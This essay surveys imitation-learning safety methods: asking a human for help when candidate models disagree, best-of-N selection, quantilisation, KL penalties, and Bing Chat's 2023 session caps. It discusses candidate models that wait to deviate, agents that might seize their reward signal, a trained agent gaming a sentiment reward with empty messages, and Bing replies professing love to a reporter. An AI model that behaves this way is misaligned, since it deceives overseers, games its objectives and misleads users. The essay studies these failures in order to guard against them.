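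The bound is far too weak to be useful numerically. With two actions, a $w$ of one in 1,000, an $\alpha$ of one in 100,000 and a history of 1,000 decisions, it falls below 1, and so is informative, only for events whose probability under the human is below about $10^{-158{,}000{,}000}$. It does establish that unlikely events stay unlikely in the limit, which earlier theory had not shown for a world that never restarts. That theory covered a driving program that gets a new car after every crash, but not one that has only one car.

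The sizes of $\alpha$ and $w$ explain the weakness. The designers should set $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude below $w$, but they can't know $w$ without knowing which model is true. Making $\alpha$ a hundred times smaller makes losing the true model a hundred times less likely, but multiplies the bound on requests by a million. Because $\alpha$ has to be smaller than $w$, the bound grows at least with the fourth power of $1/w$, so having ten times as many equally likely candidates multiplies it by at least 10,000. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence disappointing and don't know whether it can be improved. They suggest letting the human make the first decisions alone, because this usually raises the true model's weight a lot before the imitator starts.

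### Three fussy clients

In their example, the algorithm does much better than the bound. An employee of an expensive travel agency recommends restaurants to three clients. For each dinner, she specifies whether the restaurant should have each of four features: plenty of vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and an interior that looks good on Instagram. She goes by intuition and varies her choices, so each feature has a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for each client. That makes $3^{12}$, or 531,441, candidate models of the employee.

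The clients leave if they notice that someone else is choosing. A client whose restaurants have always had a Michelin star quits the first time one doesn't. The others quit once some other set of probabilities fits their restaurants more than 100 times better than the right set does.

With $\alpha$ at $10^{-14}$, the imitator asked the employee for help an average of 486.75 ± 52.63 times per run, over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, and no client ever left. Clients wanted a recommendation on roughly 12,300 steps per run, and the employee handled about 4% of those.

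After 1,000 steps of one run, the best-supported model gave a particular combination for the second client a probability of 0.22. Another retained model, about four million times less probable, gave it 0.11, so the imitator used 0.11 and left more of the choice to the employee. Such an improbable model was retained because $\alpha$ was tiny, which also means that, in theory, the chance of ever dropping the true model is at most about one in 190 million. The theoretical limit on the sum of cubed request probabilities is about $2 \times 10^{50}$, but the sum can't exceed 32,768 anyway. The simulation is therefore much better evidence than the theorem that requests can be rare, though only for a world built so that the true model is on the list.

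### When no candidate is right

Cohen and colleagues concede that real people will never match any computer model exactly. They hope that if the candidate model closest to the person rarely causes a bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it too, but they have not proved this.

Suppose one of the travel agency's clients never wants a restaurant that looks good on Instagram, but no candidate model allows a probability of zero for that feature. After the employee has answered "no" about 47 times, the only models left are those that put the probability at 1/3. The imitator asks for help only when the retained models disagree, and these are all wrong in the same way. It therefore stops asking about the feature and sends the client to photogenic restaurants one time in three.

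Christiano's coin flip would eventually catch this error, because it doesn't depend on what the models predict. A system could use both methods, as several later designs do.

### Candidates that wait

Alignment researchers were mainly interested in whether the algorithm could stop a model that waits to misbehave. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), the forum post that announced the algorithm, Cohen argued that asking for help when plausible models disagree limits what such a model can do. Suppose it eventually predicts that the human would certainly approve a harmful plan, and the algorithm also retains the true model, which gives approval a probability of 1%. The lowest probabilities across the two models are 1% for approving and 0% for refusing, so the imitator asks for help with the remaining 99% probability. If the human then refuses, the algorithm eliminates the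 harmful model because it gave refusal a probability of 0%.

Christiano asked how many requests this would take. Cohen accepted that ruling out $N$ wrong candidates could take $N$ requests if each deviated at a different moment. But he thought it preposterous to expect this in the early stages, when at least half of the candidates would fail to predict the next observation and the number of candidates would fall quickly.

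Christiano was more worried about the capable candidates that survive this stage. He would not be surprised if, among models that take a trillion bits to describe, an honest model of the human took 100 bits more than one that waits to deviate. The waiting model would then start with $2^{100}$ times as much weight, and making requests in proportion to that ratio would be unworkable. Cohen guessed that the honest model would be shorter, since the other has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it. Christiano replied that part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole, because the shortest description may be a program that writes another program.

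They also disagreed about timing. Cohen expected the waiting candidates to concentrate on the most important decisions, where one request could expose many of them. Christiano pointed out that if a request was almost certain at such a moment, a competent candidate would choose a moment when a request was less likely. This seems right to me as a point about strategy, though neither of them could say how much weight such candidates would have.

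Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, proposed a different rule for yes-or-no decisions. The designers assume that harmful models have a total weight of at most $\epsilon$. If the models that predict "yes" outweigh those that predict "no" by more than $\epsilon$, "yes" would still win without the harmful models, so the imitator answers "yes". It treats "no" the same way. Otherwise it asks the human. Christiano agreed that this settles how many requests are necessary when the human's answers never vary. But the number depends on the ratio of $\epsilon$ to the true model's weight, and he thought there was a significant chance that this ratio is $2^{100}$ or more.

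### Later theory

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) extends the idea from imitators to agents that pursue rewards. Its agent hands control to a trusted mentor when the expected value of carrying on falls to −1 or below. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's beliefs allow for a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose, since it can't rule out $-L$ in a situation unlike any in its past. Mentors also take over at random, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them.

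If $\gamma$ is the rate at which the agent discounts future rewards and $w$ is now the prior weight on the true description of its environment, the expected number of takeovers for safety is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w}$$

Because of the logarithm, a weight of $2^{-100}$ contributes a factor of only about 69 here, compared with at least $2^{400}$ in the imitator's bound. The random takeovers are a bigger burden, because on the paper's schedule, with a $\gamma$ of 0.99, a mentor is still in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step and about 4% around the trillionth.

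The safety theorem covers events that a short program can recognise. If the program is $K$ bits long and $L$ is at least $2^{K+C}$ for some constant $C$, the agent never causes the event before a mentor has. Each extra bit doubles both the required $L$ and the limit on safety takeovers. The restriction applies to good new events as well as bad ones, so it also rules out achievements beyond the mentors' ability. Ebtekar and Cohen add that no computer can run the exact agent, that the mentors must be safe, and that the agent might build a successor without the safeguard.

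Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, don't use weighted candidates. Their agent asks for help when the current situation is too far from every earlier situation in which the mentor chose the action the agent now proposes. It also asks at random, which combines Christiano's method with Cohen's. The key assumption is that an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. For instance, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot usually call for the same treatment.

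Over $T$ steps, both the number of requests and the agent's shortfall against the mentor grow at most roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out the constants, the share of steps with a request would be:

| Dimensions | Over a million steps | Over a trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |
| 100 | 93% | 87% |

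A patient's condition surely takes more than ten numbers to describe, so this guarantee alone would save a doctor little work. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting with a set of recorded decisions, which could lower the figures considerably. They also admit that the agent needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

An earlier result shows why such assumptions are hard to avoid. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general an agent must either keep asking at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor is perfectly safe. For example, an agent might face 10,000 types of situation, each with two possible actions, where the safe action in one type gives no clue about the others. If it makes 1,000 requests in a million steps, it has to guess in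 at least 90% of the types, and about half its guesses are wrong. If each wrong action carries an average one-in-40,000 risk of catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about one in 77,000. An agent can be safe with few requests if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn, from a family of patterns the agent knows in advance.

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies a system that pays experts for answers and learns to correct those answers instead of simply adopting them. Its bound counts both poor decisions about whom to ask and the errors made while the system is learning the corrections. Correcting answers may give better predictions than copying an expert, but a corrected answer is no longer what the expert would have said.

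### Approximations

Nobody has tested the 2022 imitator on a large model. Cohen and colleagues later proposed using it to restrain a reward-seeking agent, but they call the exact calculation intractable and say they lack the tools to evaluate the idea in practice. A serious list of candidate programs would be enormous, and the algorithm would have to update and compare them all. Christiano expected efficient systems to run just one model most of the time, as a trained neural network does.

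A method that takes less computation is to train several networks on the same examples and ask for help when they disagree. In their review of earlier experiments, Cohen and colleagues describe a 2019 system by Menda and others that did this and was more robust. In Zhang and Cho's 2017 driving simulator, a separate model predicted the imitator's error, and the system asked for help when the predicted error passed a threshold. These systems made few requests and few serious mistakes, but all worked in environments that restart.

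A few networks are a poor substitute for a full set of candidates. Networks trained on the same data can share the same mistakes, like the travel agency's models of the client who dislikes Instagram, and then there is no disagreement to show that the imitator should ask for help. The theorems don't cover these networks, because there may be no accurate model of the human among them.

### The price in time and delay

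This approach doesn't forbid any questions. When an epidemic starts, the imitator can send the first patients to the doctor and learn from her decisions. If the imitator handled 10,000 cases a year at a hospital and asked for help with 4% of them, the same rate as at the travel agency, the doctor would decide 400 cases. At half an hour each, that would take her 200 hours a year.

Those hours would be bunched together, because a new disease produces many unfamiliar cases in the same week, when the doctor is busiest. Hoque and others found in 2021 that people often prefer several requests in a row to the same number scattered over a day. Their system therefore keeps asking until the estimated error has fallen well below the level that triggered the first request, so it makes more requests but interrupts people less often.

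The delay matters more when a decision is urgent. A patient has to wait for the doctor's answer, and a self-driving car needs its backup driver to respond within seconds. The theorems assume that the human always answers, and those that compare whole histories also assume that an action has the same effect whether the imitator or the human chose it. A slow answer breaks the second assumption, since antibiotics given a day late are not the same treatment as antibiotics given on time.

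Christiano also questioned whether stopping to ask is safe when many systems do it at once. If thousands of imitators encounter the same unfamiliar event, such as a market crash, they could all stop and send their questions to people who have never seen such an event either.

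## Letting an optimiser search through an imitator's answers: why the number of queries matters

Asking for help addresses an imitator's uncertainty about a single question, but its users may collect many answers. A hospital might have a model write a thousand treatment plans in a doctor's style, have a second program score them, and use the plan with the highest score. Engineers call this best-of-N sampling, where N is the number of answers. Even if the imitation is very good, the chosen plan may be one the doctor would almost never have written.

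### Ten answers or a thousand

Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is dangerous and that the imitator draws each answer independently. The probability that N answers include at least one dangerous one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^N$$

which is about 0.1% for ten answers, 9.5% for a thousand and 63% for ten thousand.

How much the number of queries matters depends on the scoring program. If its scores have nothing to do with danger, the winner is dangerous one time in 10,000, however many answers are scored. If dangerous answers score badly, a longer search makes the result safer. But if they score best, a dangerous answer wins whenever the batch contains one, so a search through a thousand plans ends in a dangerous one 9.5% of the time, about 950 times the risk of asking once. Dangerous answers can easily score best when the score leaves something out. For example, a program that rates plans by predicted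 speed of recovery will favour a doubled dose if it ignores side effects.

Best-of-N selection makes a dangerous answer at most N times as likely as it is in a single draw, so a cap on queries also caps this factor. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous and the hospital accepts a risk of 0.1% per plan, it can let the program compare up to ten answers.

To set the cap this way, the hospital has to know the failure rate, and a small test may not show it. If a model fails once in 10,000 answers, a test of 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of containing no failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how likely the model is to misbehave on each query, even if it didn't do so in the test. The highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so the researchers can extrapolate it. They used 900 queries to forecast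 the risk for 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is a wide margin for a hospital choosing between a cap of ten and a cap of a hundred. The method also assumes that later queries resemble the ones in the test.

### How far selection moves the answers

KL divergence gives another measure of the search. Rank the imitator's possible answers by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, so that the rank $u$ of a single answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in between. The best of N answers has rank $u$ with density $N u^{N-1}$, and its divergence from the imitator's ordinary answers is

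$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \ln\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This comes to about 1.4 nats for ten answers, 5.9 for a thousand and 12.8 for a million, assuming that no two answers tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound in general. The true figure can be much lower. For example, selection has no effect on an imitator that always gives the same answer.

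Two systems with the same divergence can carry very different risks. Best-of-ten spreads its divergence of 1.4 nats over all the better answers, so it can raise the probability of the dangerous answer from 0.01% to at most 0.1%. An optimiser that could concentrate the same divergence on the dangerous answer could raise its probability to about 21%. With 9.2 nats, it could give that answer every time.

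### Picking at random from the better answers

In 2015 Taylor proposed quantilisation, a gentler kind of selection. A program ranks the possible answers by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, for example the top tenth. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary from the research institute where Taylor worked, the main guarantee is that the expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the harm from an ordinary answer, so 10 times for the top tenth and 100 times for the top hundredth. This holds even if the people who set up the program don't know what the harm is.

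No other method with the same guarantee gets a better average score. If no answer may become more than ten times as likely as before, a program scores best by making the highest-scoring answers ten times as likely until the probabilities add up to 1, which means picking at random from the top tenth. Best-of-ten has the same tenfold limit but does slightly worse, because its winner ranks at the 91st percentile on average, while a random pick from the top tenth averages the 95th. Best-of-N needs 19 answers to match that, which raises the limit on risk to 19-fold.

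A quantiliser can still make many queries. Suppose the hospital's program draws 1,000 plans and picks at random from the best 100. Even if every dangerous plan scores among the best 100, the chance of using one is only about 0.1%, compared with 9.5% for taking the top plan. So the danger comes from how sharply the program selects, and a cap on queries is a crude way to limit that. The cap is practical, though, because designers can enforce it without knowing what users do with the answers.

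Taylor also showed that quantilisers do badly when they make repeated decisions. If a quantiliser picks from the top tenth separately for each of ten trades, a ruinous combination of trades can become up to $10^{10}$ times as likely. Treating all ten trades as one choice keeps the factor at ten, but the program then has to compare whole sequences of trades. Quantilisers also do badly when people's ordinary actions carry large risks that are offset by large benefits, because the quantiliser may multiply the harm by ten without doing the same for the benefit.

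Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, tested the method on three simulated tasks, with recordings of human play as the base and a deliberately flawed score. In one task, a robot was supposed to hop forwards, but the score rewarded it for leaning forwards. An agent trained only on the score leaned and fell over. In a pinball game, such an agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce forever. The quantilisers did better than these agents on all three tasks. Only the strictest quantiliser, which copied the top 1% of recordings, clearly beat plain imitation, and only at hopping. On the other two tasks, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. In theory, the method was best suited to the pinball game, the only task where its guarantee applied. Carey also shows that the guarantee requires the flawed score to err by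 overrating actions. If the score underrates them, either plain imitation or plain optimisation has the better guarantee.

### A penalty for leaving the imitator

Companies that build chatbots combine imitation with optimisation. They start with a model that predicts human text, then use reinforcement learning to raise a score while penalising KL divergence from the original model. The penalty is meant to keep the new model from saying things a person would almost never say. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues argue that this fails for a capable agent if the original model is only an imitation of a trusted human.

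Part of the problem is that KL divergence depends on its direction. Training the imitator makes $\mathrm{KL}(\text{human}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$ small, and the penalty keeps $\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$ small. But people care about $\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{human})$, which can be infinite even when both of the others are tiny. Suppose a doctor would never prescribe a certain drug, but the imitator is uncertain about this and gives it a probability of one in 10,000. Then $\mathrm{KL}(\text{human}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$ is about 0.0001 nats. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator incurs no penalty, but it occasionally prescribes the drug, so $\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{human})$ is infinite.

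That alone wouldn't let the agent prescribe the drug to everyone. If the imitator gave each patient a separate one-in-10,000 chance of being prescribed the drug, prescribing it to 1,000 patients would add up to about 9,200 nats. But a Bayesian imitator updates on the record so far, including the agent's own actions. After a few such prescriptions, it starts to assign a high probability to the next one, and the number of nats each further prescription adds falls towards zero.

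Simple changes in behaviour take especially few bits. The ideal imitator in the paper gives more weight to short programs, like the predictor in Christiano's argument about simulated universes, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. One such program behaves like the doctor until the first patient with a new disease arrives, and from then on prescribes the same drug to everyone. It fits the records just as well as a program that describes the doctor correctly. If the extra instruction takes 20 bits, the program has about a millionth of the correct program's weight. The imitator can't rule it out, because some doctors might really react to a new disease that way. An agent that wants to prescribe the drug to everyone therefore needs only about 20 bits, or 14 nats, in total, however many patients follow. An elaborate change in behaviour would need a long instruction, and so far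 more bits.

### The theorem

Theorem 1 of the paper applies the same reasoning to the behaviour that earns the most reward. Write $\xi$ for the imitator, $h$ for everything that has happened so far, and $U$ for the score the agent pursues. Let $E$ be an event that has just happened for the first time, and let $K(\cdot)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. Then for any target $v$ below the highest expected score achievable from this point, some policy $\pi$ exceeds the target while its total divergence from the imitator, over the whole remaining period, stays below

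$$K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big) + d \ \text{ bits}$$

The constant $d$ covers the code for a search and a few conditional statements. The third term is the length of a number that sets when the search stops. For an agent that adds up its rewards, $K(U)$ is very small. The bound doesn't depend on how safe the human is or how long the agent will run.

To prove it, Cohen and colleagues start with a program that searches for a policy with an expected score above $v$. For each candidate model $\nu$ of the human, they build a twin, $\nu'$, which makes the same predictions as $\nu$ until $E$ happens and then follows the high-scoring policy. The twin is a valid program, so it is already among the imitator's candidate models. Let $\Delta$ be the number of bits in the bound. The twin is at most $\Delta$ bits longer than $\nu$, so its starting weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of $\nu$.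 The two make identical predictions until $E$ happens, so no evidence before then can change the ratio of their weights. When $E$ happens, the twins together therefore hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's total weight. The imitator then gives any sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the high-scoring policy gives it, so the divergence is at most $\Delta$ bits.

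The agent can wait to act on this, behaving exactly like the imitator without penalty until something simple and new occurs.

More training data reduces this problem extremely slowly. Data from before $E$ can't distinguish a model from its twin, so more data helps only by using up simple events, which makes the next new event take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof relies on the fact that reaching a given time step is itself a new event, and that some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. After a billion steps, for example, "step one trillion" is still to come. They also mention that self-driving cars keep meeting unprecedented road conditions even though their developers have enormous datasets.

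The theorem concerns an ideal reasoner that no computer can run. It shows only that a high-scoring policy exists with a small KL divergence from the imitator, and an actual agent would still have to find that policy. The result is also worrying only if a near-maximal score is bad. Cohen and colleagues think this is plausible for an agent in the real world, which might secure the highest reward permanently by taking control of the reward signal and stopping people from interfering. They don't conclude that developers should replace KL divergence with a simpler measure, because if the constraint used total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved, the only actions to become more likely would be those that maximise the flawed score, even if the imitator were a perfect copy of the human.

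### A teacher who says nothing

To test whether this happens in a real language model, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model trained only to predict text, played the student. After each student reply, a small program rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the agent's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (word fragments). The same Mixtral model was also the imitator that the agent had to stay close to.

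Developers usually apply a fixed penalty per token. That didn't work here, because the penalty did not restrain the agent once it had found a rewarding strategy, and a larger penalty stopped it from learning anything. Cohen and colleagues instead built a network that could not exceed a total budget of KL divergence for each conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned much less than the others. For comparison, selecting the best of about 60,000 conversations would use 10 nats, and selecting the best of about 1.3 billion would use 20.

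The agents with 20 nats learned to send empty messages. The student tended to answer an empty message from the teacher with an empty reply, which the rating program treated as neutral and scored 0.5. Two empty replies earned as much as one delighted reply and used very few of the conversation's 256 tokens. These agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more replies. They used most of their nats in the first few messages. After that, the imitator predicted more empty messages, so continuing to send them used almost no nats. The agents with 10 nats didn't have enough to change the spacing or to make sure that every reply was empty, but they used almost all their nats trying and partly succeeded.

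GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations without knowing the theory:

| Comparison | Judged to have the better teacher | Judged to have the more complex, less predictable teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Original model against 10-nat agent | Original model, 84.7% | Original model, 71.0% |
| Original model against 20-nat agent | Original model, 88.7% | Original model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

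Doubling the length of the conversation while keeping the same budget halved the divergence per token but didn't make the agents more human. Empty messages were about as frequent as before for the 10-nat agents and more frequent for the 20-nat ones. Developers who watch the divergence per token could therefore miss a change that affects the whole conversation.

A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the imitator does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence in even one in 22,000 of the conversations behind the training data. If they are right, the agents were further from real people than from the imitator, as the argument about direction predicts.

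They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, since a silent teacher is rude and useless but threatens nobody. The experiment also doesn't test one step of the argument. In the theorem, the harmful behaviour is simple because a short program can search for whatever maximises the score, whereas silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the score. The agents did use a small budget to push the imitator into a simple, inhuman pattern, but nobody has shown a trained agent waiting for a new event and then carrying out a sophisticated plan.

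Their remedy is to measure the divergence from an imitator that asks for help when unsure. With high probability, such an imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human would, and it follows that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{cautious imitator}) \ge \mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{human})$$

A limit on the left side therefore also limits the right side, and no finite limit permits anything the human would never do. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The agent has to stop and ask when no action within the limit is left. They concede that any rule against radically inhuman behaviour also limits how far the agent can surpass people.

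### Judges under pressure

Many scoring programs imitate humans. A reward model, for example, learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer a person would prefer. That question never changes, but an optimiser keeps changing the answers the model scores, and these can become very different from anything in its training data.

As a simple example, suppose an answer's true quality equals its rank under the reward model, except that the top-ranked 1% of answers are worthless and rank highly only because they exploit the model's errors.

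| Answers compared | KL divergence in nats | Chance that the winner is a trick | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 9.6% | 0.81 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 63% | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 99.996% | 0.00004 |

The best cap here is about ten. With a hundred answers, the highest-scoring one is worse on average than a single answer picked at random. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that under fairly general conditions the average true quality changes direction at most once as N grows, though it may also rise or fall throughout. In their experiment, which was much like the example, the reward model was wrong only about its top 5% of 60,000 responses. With about 50 or more answers, a selection rule that favours high scores without always taking the highest got about 10% more true quality than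 best-of-N. Finding the right setting requires a sample of true scores, so somebody has to judge a batch of answers properly at least once.

Quality can peak at a small N. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dubois and others in which quality fell once N went above 16. A quarter of the preference labels in that experiment were wrong, which is about as much disagreement as real annotators show.

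In robotics, softer selection has helped less. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes robot controllers that compare up to 75 candidates and increasingly pick ones whose scores are too optimistic. No single degree of softness was best for both finishing the task and avoiding safety violations. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports better results from lowering the scores of answers that appear unlike the reward model's training data. With this penalty, quality kept improving as N grew, while with ordinary best-of-N it rose and then fell. This would be expected if the answers that exploit the reward model's errors lie mostly outside its training distribution.

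More human data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of human comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the optimiser may use. If the divergence isn't the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the gain by only about 41%. Going past $K \approx \log M$ brings no further benefit and risks making the answers worse. The formula fitted their experiments closely, including those with best-of-N, though a large reward model supplied the preferences in place of people. Collecting new human judgements as the optimiser changes its answers, somewhat as Christiano's loop would, also has limits. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeated retraining slows the damage,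 with smaller gains each time.

A good test score also doesn't show that a judge will withstand optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to judge short stories, then trained other models to write stories those judges would rate highly. Judges that reasoned in writing before each verdict were more accurate on a fixed test than judges that answered at once. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered at once produced better writers, according to a larger reference model. One writer trained against a reasoning judge reached a rating of 803, then fell to 501 as training continued, below the 542 of a writer whose judge had received no special training. The reference model is imperfect. It agreed with readers' votes on 79% of human-written pairs, and nobody checked it against people on the later machine-written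 stories. The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so written reasoning may not be the cause of the difference. Even so, a judge's accuracy on a fixed list of stories appears to be a poor guide to how it will rate stories that a program has written to score well with it.

### What a cap on queries can do

The first few answers bring most of the benefit of searching. If an answer's value is its rank, the best of ten achieves 82% of the possible improvement over a single answer, and the best of a hundred achieves 98%. Going from ten answers to a hundred also raises the limit on risk from 10-fold to 100-fold. A low cap therefore sacrifices little in routine work, but it sacrifices much more when users need something rare, because ten answers will include a one-in-a-thousand idea only 1% of the time. The cap excludes rare good answers as effectively as rare bad ones. A long search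 makes sense where a machine can reliably check the answer, as with a mathematical proof, at least if nothing else about the answer can do harm.

The query cap has to cover the whole search. A hundred users with ten queries each can pool their answers and choose the best of a thousand. A user with a private copy of the imitator can ignore the cap altogether. A limit that applies only when people use the finished system would not have prevented the silent teacher either, because the agent searched during its six million steps of training.

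The N-fold limit also assumes that a program first draws its answers from the imitator in the ordinary way and then selects among them. A user who adapts each question to the last answer can search much faster. If every answer shows which half of the remaining phrasings contains a weak spot, 20 queries can find one phrasing among a million. Short answers without scores or explanations make this kind of search harder, so a cap on queries works better when combined with them.

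Limiting the number of queries does not protect against a single bad answer to a strange question. Suppose the first patient with a new disease arrives, and a model imitating a doctor has a 30% chance of recommending something harmful. If the hospital asks once and follows the advice, N is 1, the divergence is zero and there is no search, but the patient still faces a 30% risk. To reduce it, the hospital would have to keep such questions away from the imitator, or use one that detects unfamiliar questions and passes them to the doctor.

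## Capping the length of a conversation: Bing Chat in 2023 and later evidence on long chats

A cap can also limit how many questions a user asks in a row. In February 2023, Microsoft set one for Bing Chat, the chatbot in its search engine, after long conversations produced some very strange replies.

### How far a chatbot imitates people

GPT-4, the model behind Bing Chat, began as an imitator of humans. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) explains that it was first trained to predict the words in large amounts of text. A model at this stage can continue a love letter or a quarrel much as its writer might.

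Developers then train the model to answer as one character, a helpful assistant. No real person has ever been this assistant, so there are no human answers that can settle what the model should have said. But the character seems to draw on human ones. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a pattern of internal activity that goes with the assistant character. When they strengthened it in models that had not yet been trained as assistants, the models more often described themselves in roles such as therapist or consultant. They conclude that assistant training ties a model only loosely to its character.

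### From five turns to thirty

Microsoft announced the chatbot on 7 February 2023 in *Reinventing search with a new AI-powered Microsoft Bing and Edge*. Within days, journalists were publishing odd conversations with it. *Bing Unbound* describes one in which the chatbot declared its love for a New York Times reporter and insisted that he and his wife didn't love each other. In another, it claimed to have controlled its developers' webcams.

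About a week after Bing Chat launched, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into unhelpful replies in the wrong tone. Microsoft thought that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the person asking.

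On 17 February 2023, Microsoft limited Bing Chat users to five turns per session and 50 per day (OnMSFT, *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session*, 2023). A turn is one question and its reply. After the fifth turn, users had to start a new topic, and the earlier conversation was cleared from the model's context.

Four days later, Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day. Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge - Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions* attributed the original cap to "a handful of cases" involving long sessions, and said internal testing would not typically turn up sessions of that length.

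Microsoft raised the session limit to 10 turns on 8 March (Digital Trends, 2023) and to 20 by the end of the month (Tech Newsday, *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit*, 2023). On 1 June it raised the session limit to 30 and the daily limit to 300 (Neowin, *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns*, 2023).

### What the limit cost users

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, which introduced the cap, reports that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, which is 25 turns if every question gets one reply. Roughly estimated, the cap would have cut short at least 10,000 conversations in every million, and the number could be nearer 100,000 if "vast majority" means nine in ten.

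The longest conversations also make up a larger share of total use than of all conversations. If the other 99% averaged three turns, the longest 1% would account for at least 8% of all turns. Someone who wanted 25 turns on one subject would have needed five sessions and had to explain the subject again four times. Users soon asked for longer chats to be restored.

A limit of five questions was far below the 15 at which Microsoft had reported trouble, so it probably ended many conversations that were going well. By the end of March, the limit had risen to 20, which allowed sessions as long as those Microsoft had blamed in February. By then the company had also added a choice of tones and, according to its release notes, adjusted behaviour that made some replies seem defensive or adversarial. Its posts don't compare similar sessions with and without the cap, so they can't show how much the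 cap itself helped.

### Why one bad reply can lead to another

By the fifteenth question, Bing Chat's model could have 14 of its own replies in its context. If one of them was hostile or bizarre, the model had to continue a conversation that included it. Such conversations often get worse in human writing, so a model that imitates human writing well will tend to make them worse too. Copying an angry user's tone is a milder form of the same behaviour.

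*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short derivation of how fast such errors can build up. Suppose that each reply has a probability $\epsilon$ of going wrong as long as all the earlier ones were good, and that after one error every later reply is bad too. The first error comes at turn $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$ and spoils the remaining $T-t+1$ turns of a conversation of length $T$. The expected number of bad replies is

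$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \approx \frac{\epsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

where the approximation holds when $\epsilon T$ is small. The number therefore grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. With an $\epsilon$ of 1%, Bing's successive limits would have allowed:

| Turns per session | Date of the limit in 2023 | Bad replies if the model recovers at once | Bad replies if it never recovers |
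|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 February | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 8 March | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 20 | End of March | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 1 June | 0.30 | 4.2 |

If the model never recovers, one session of 30 turns has 4.2 bad replies on average, while six sessions of five turns have about 0.9 in total. Clearing the context prevents almost four-fifths of the bad replies without reducing the number of questions the user asks. If the model recovers at once, clearing the context doesn't prevent any bad replies.

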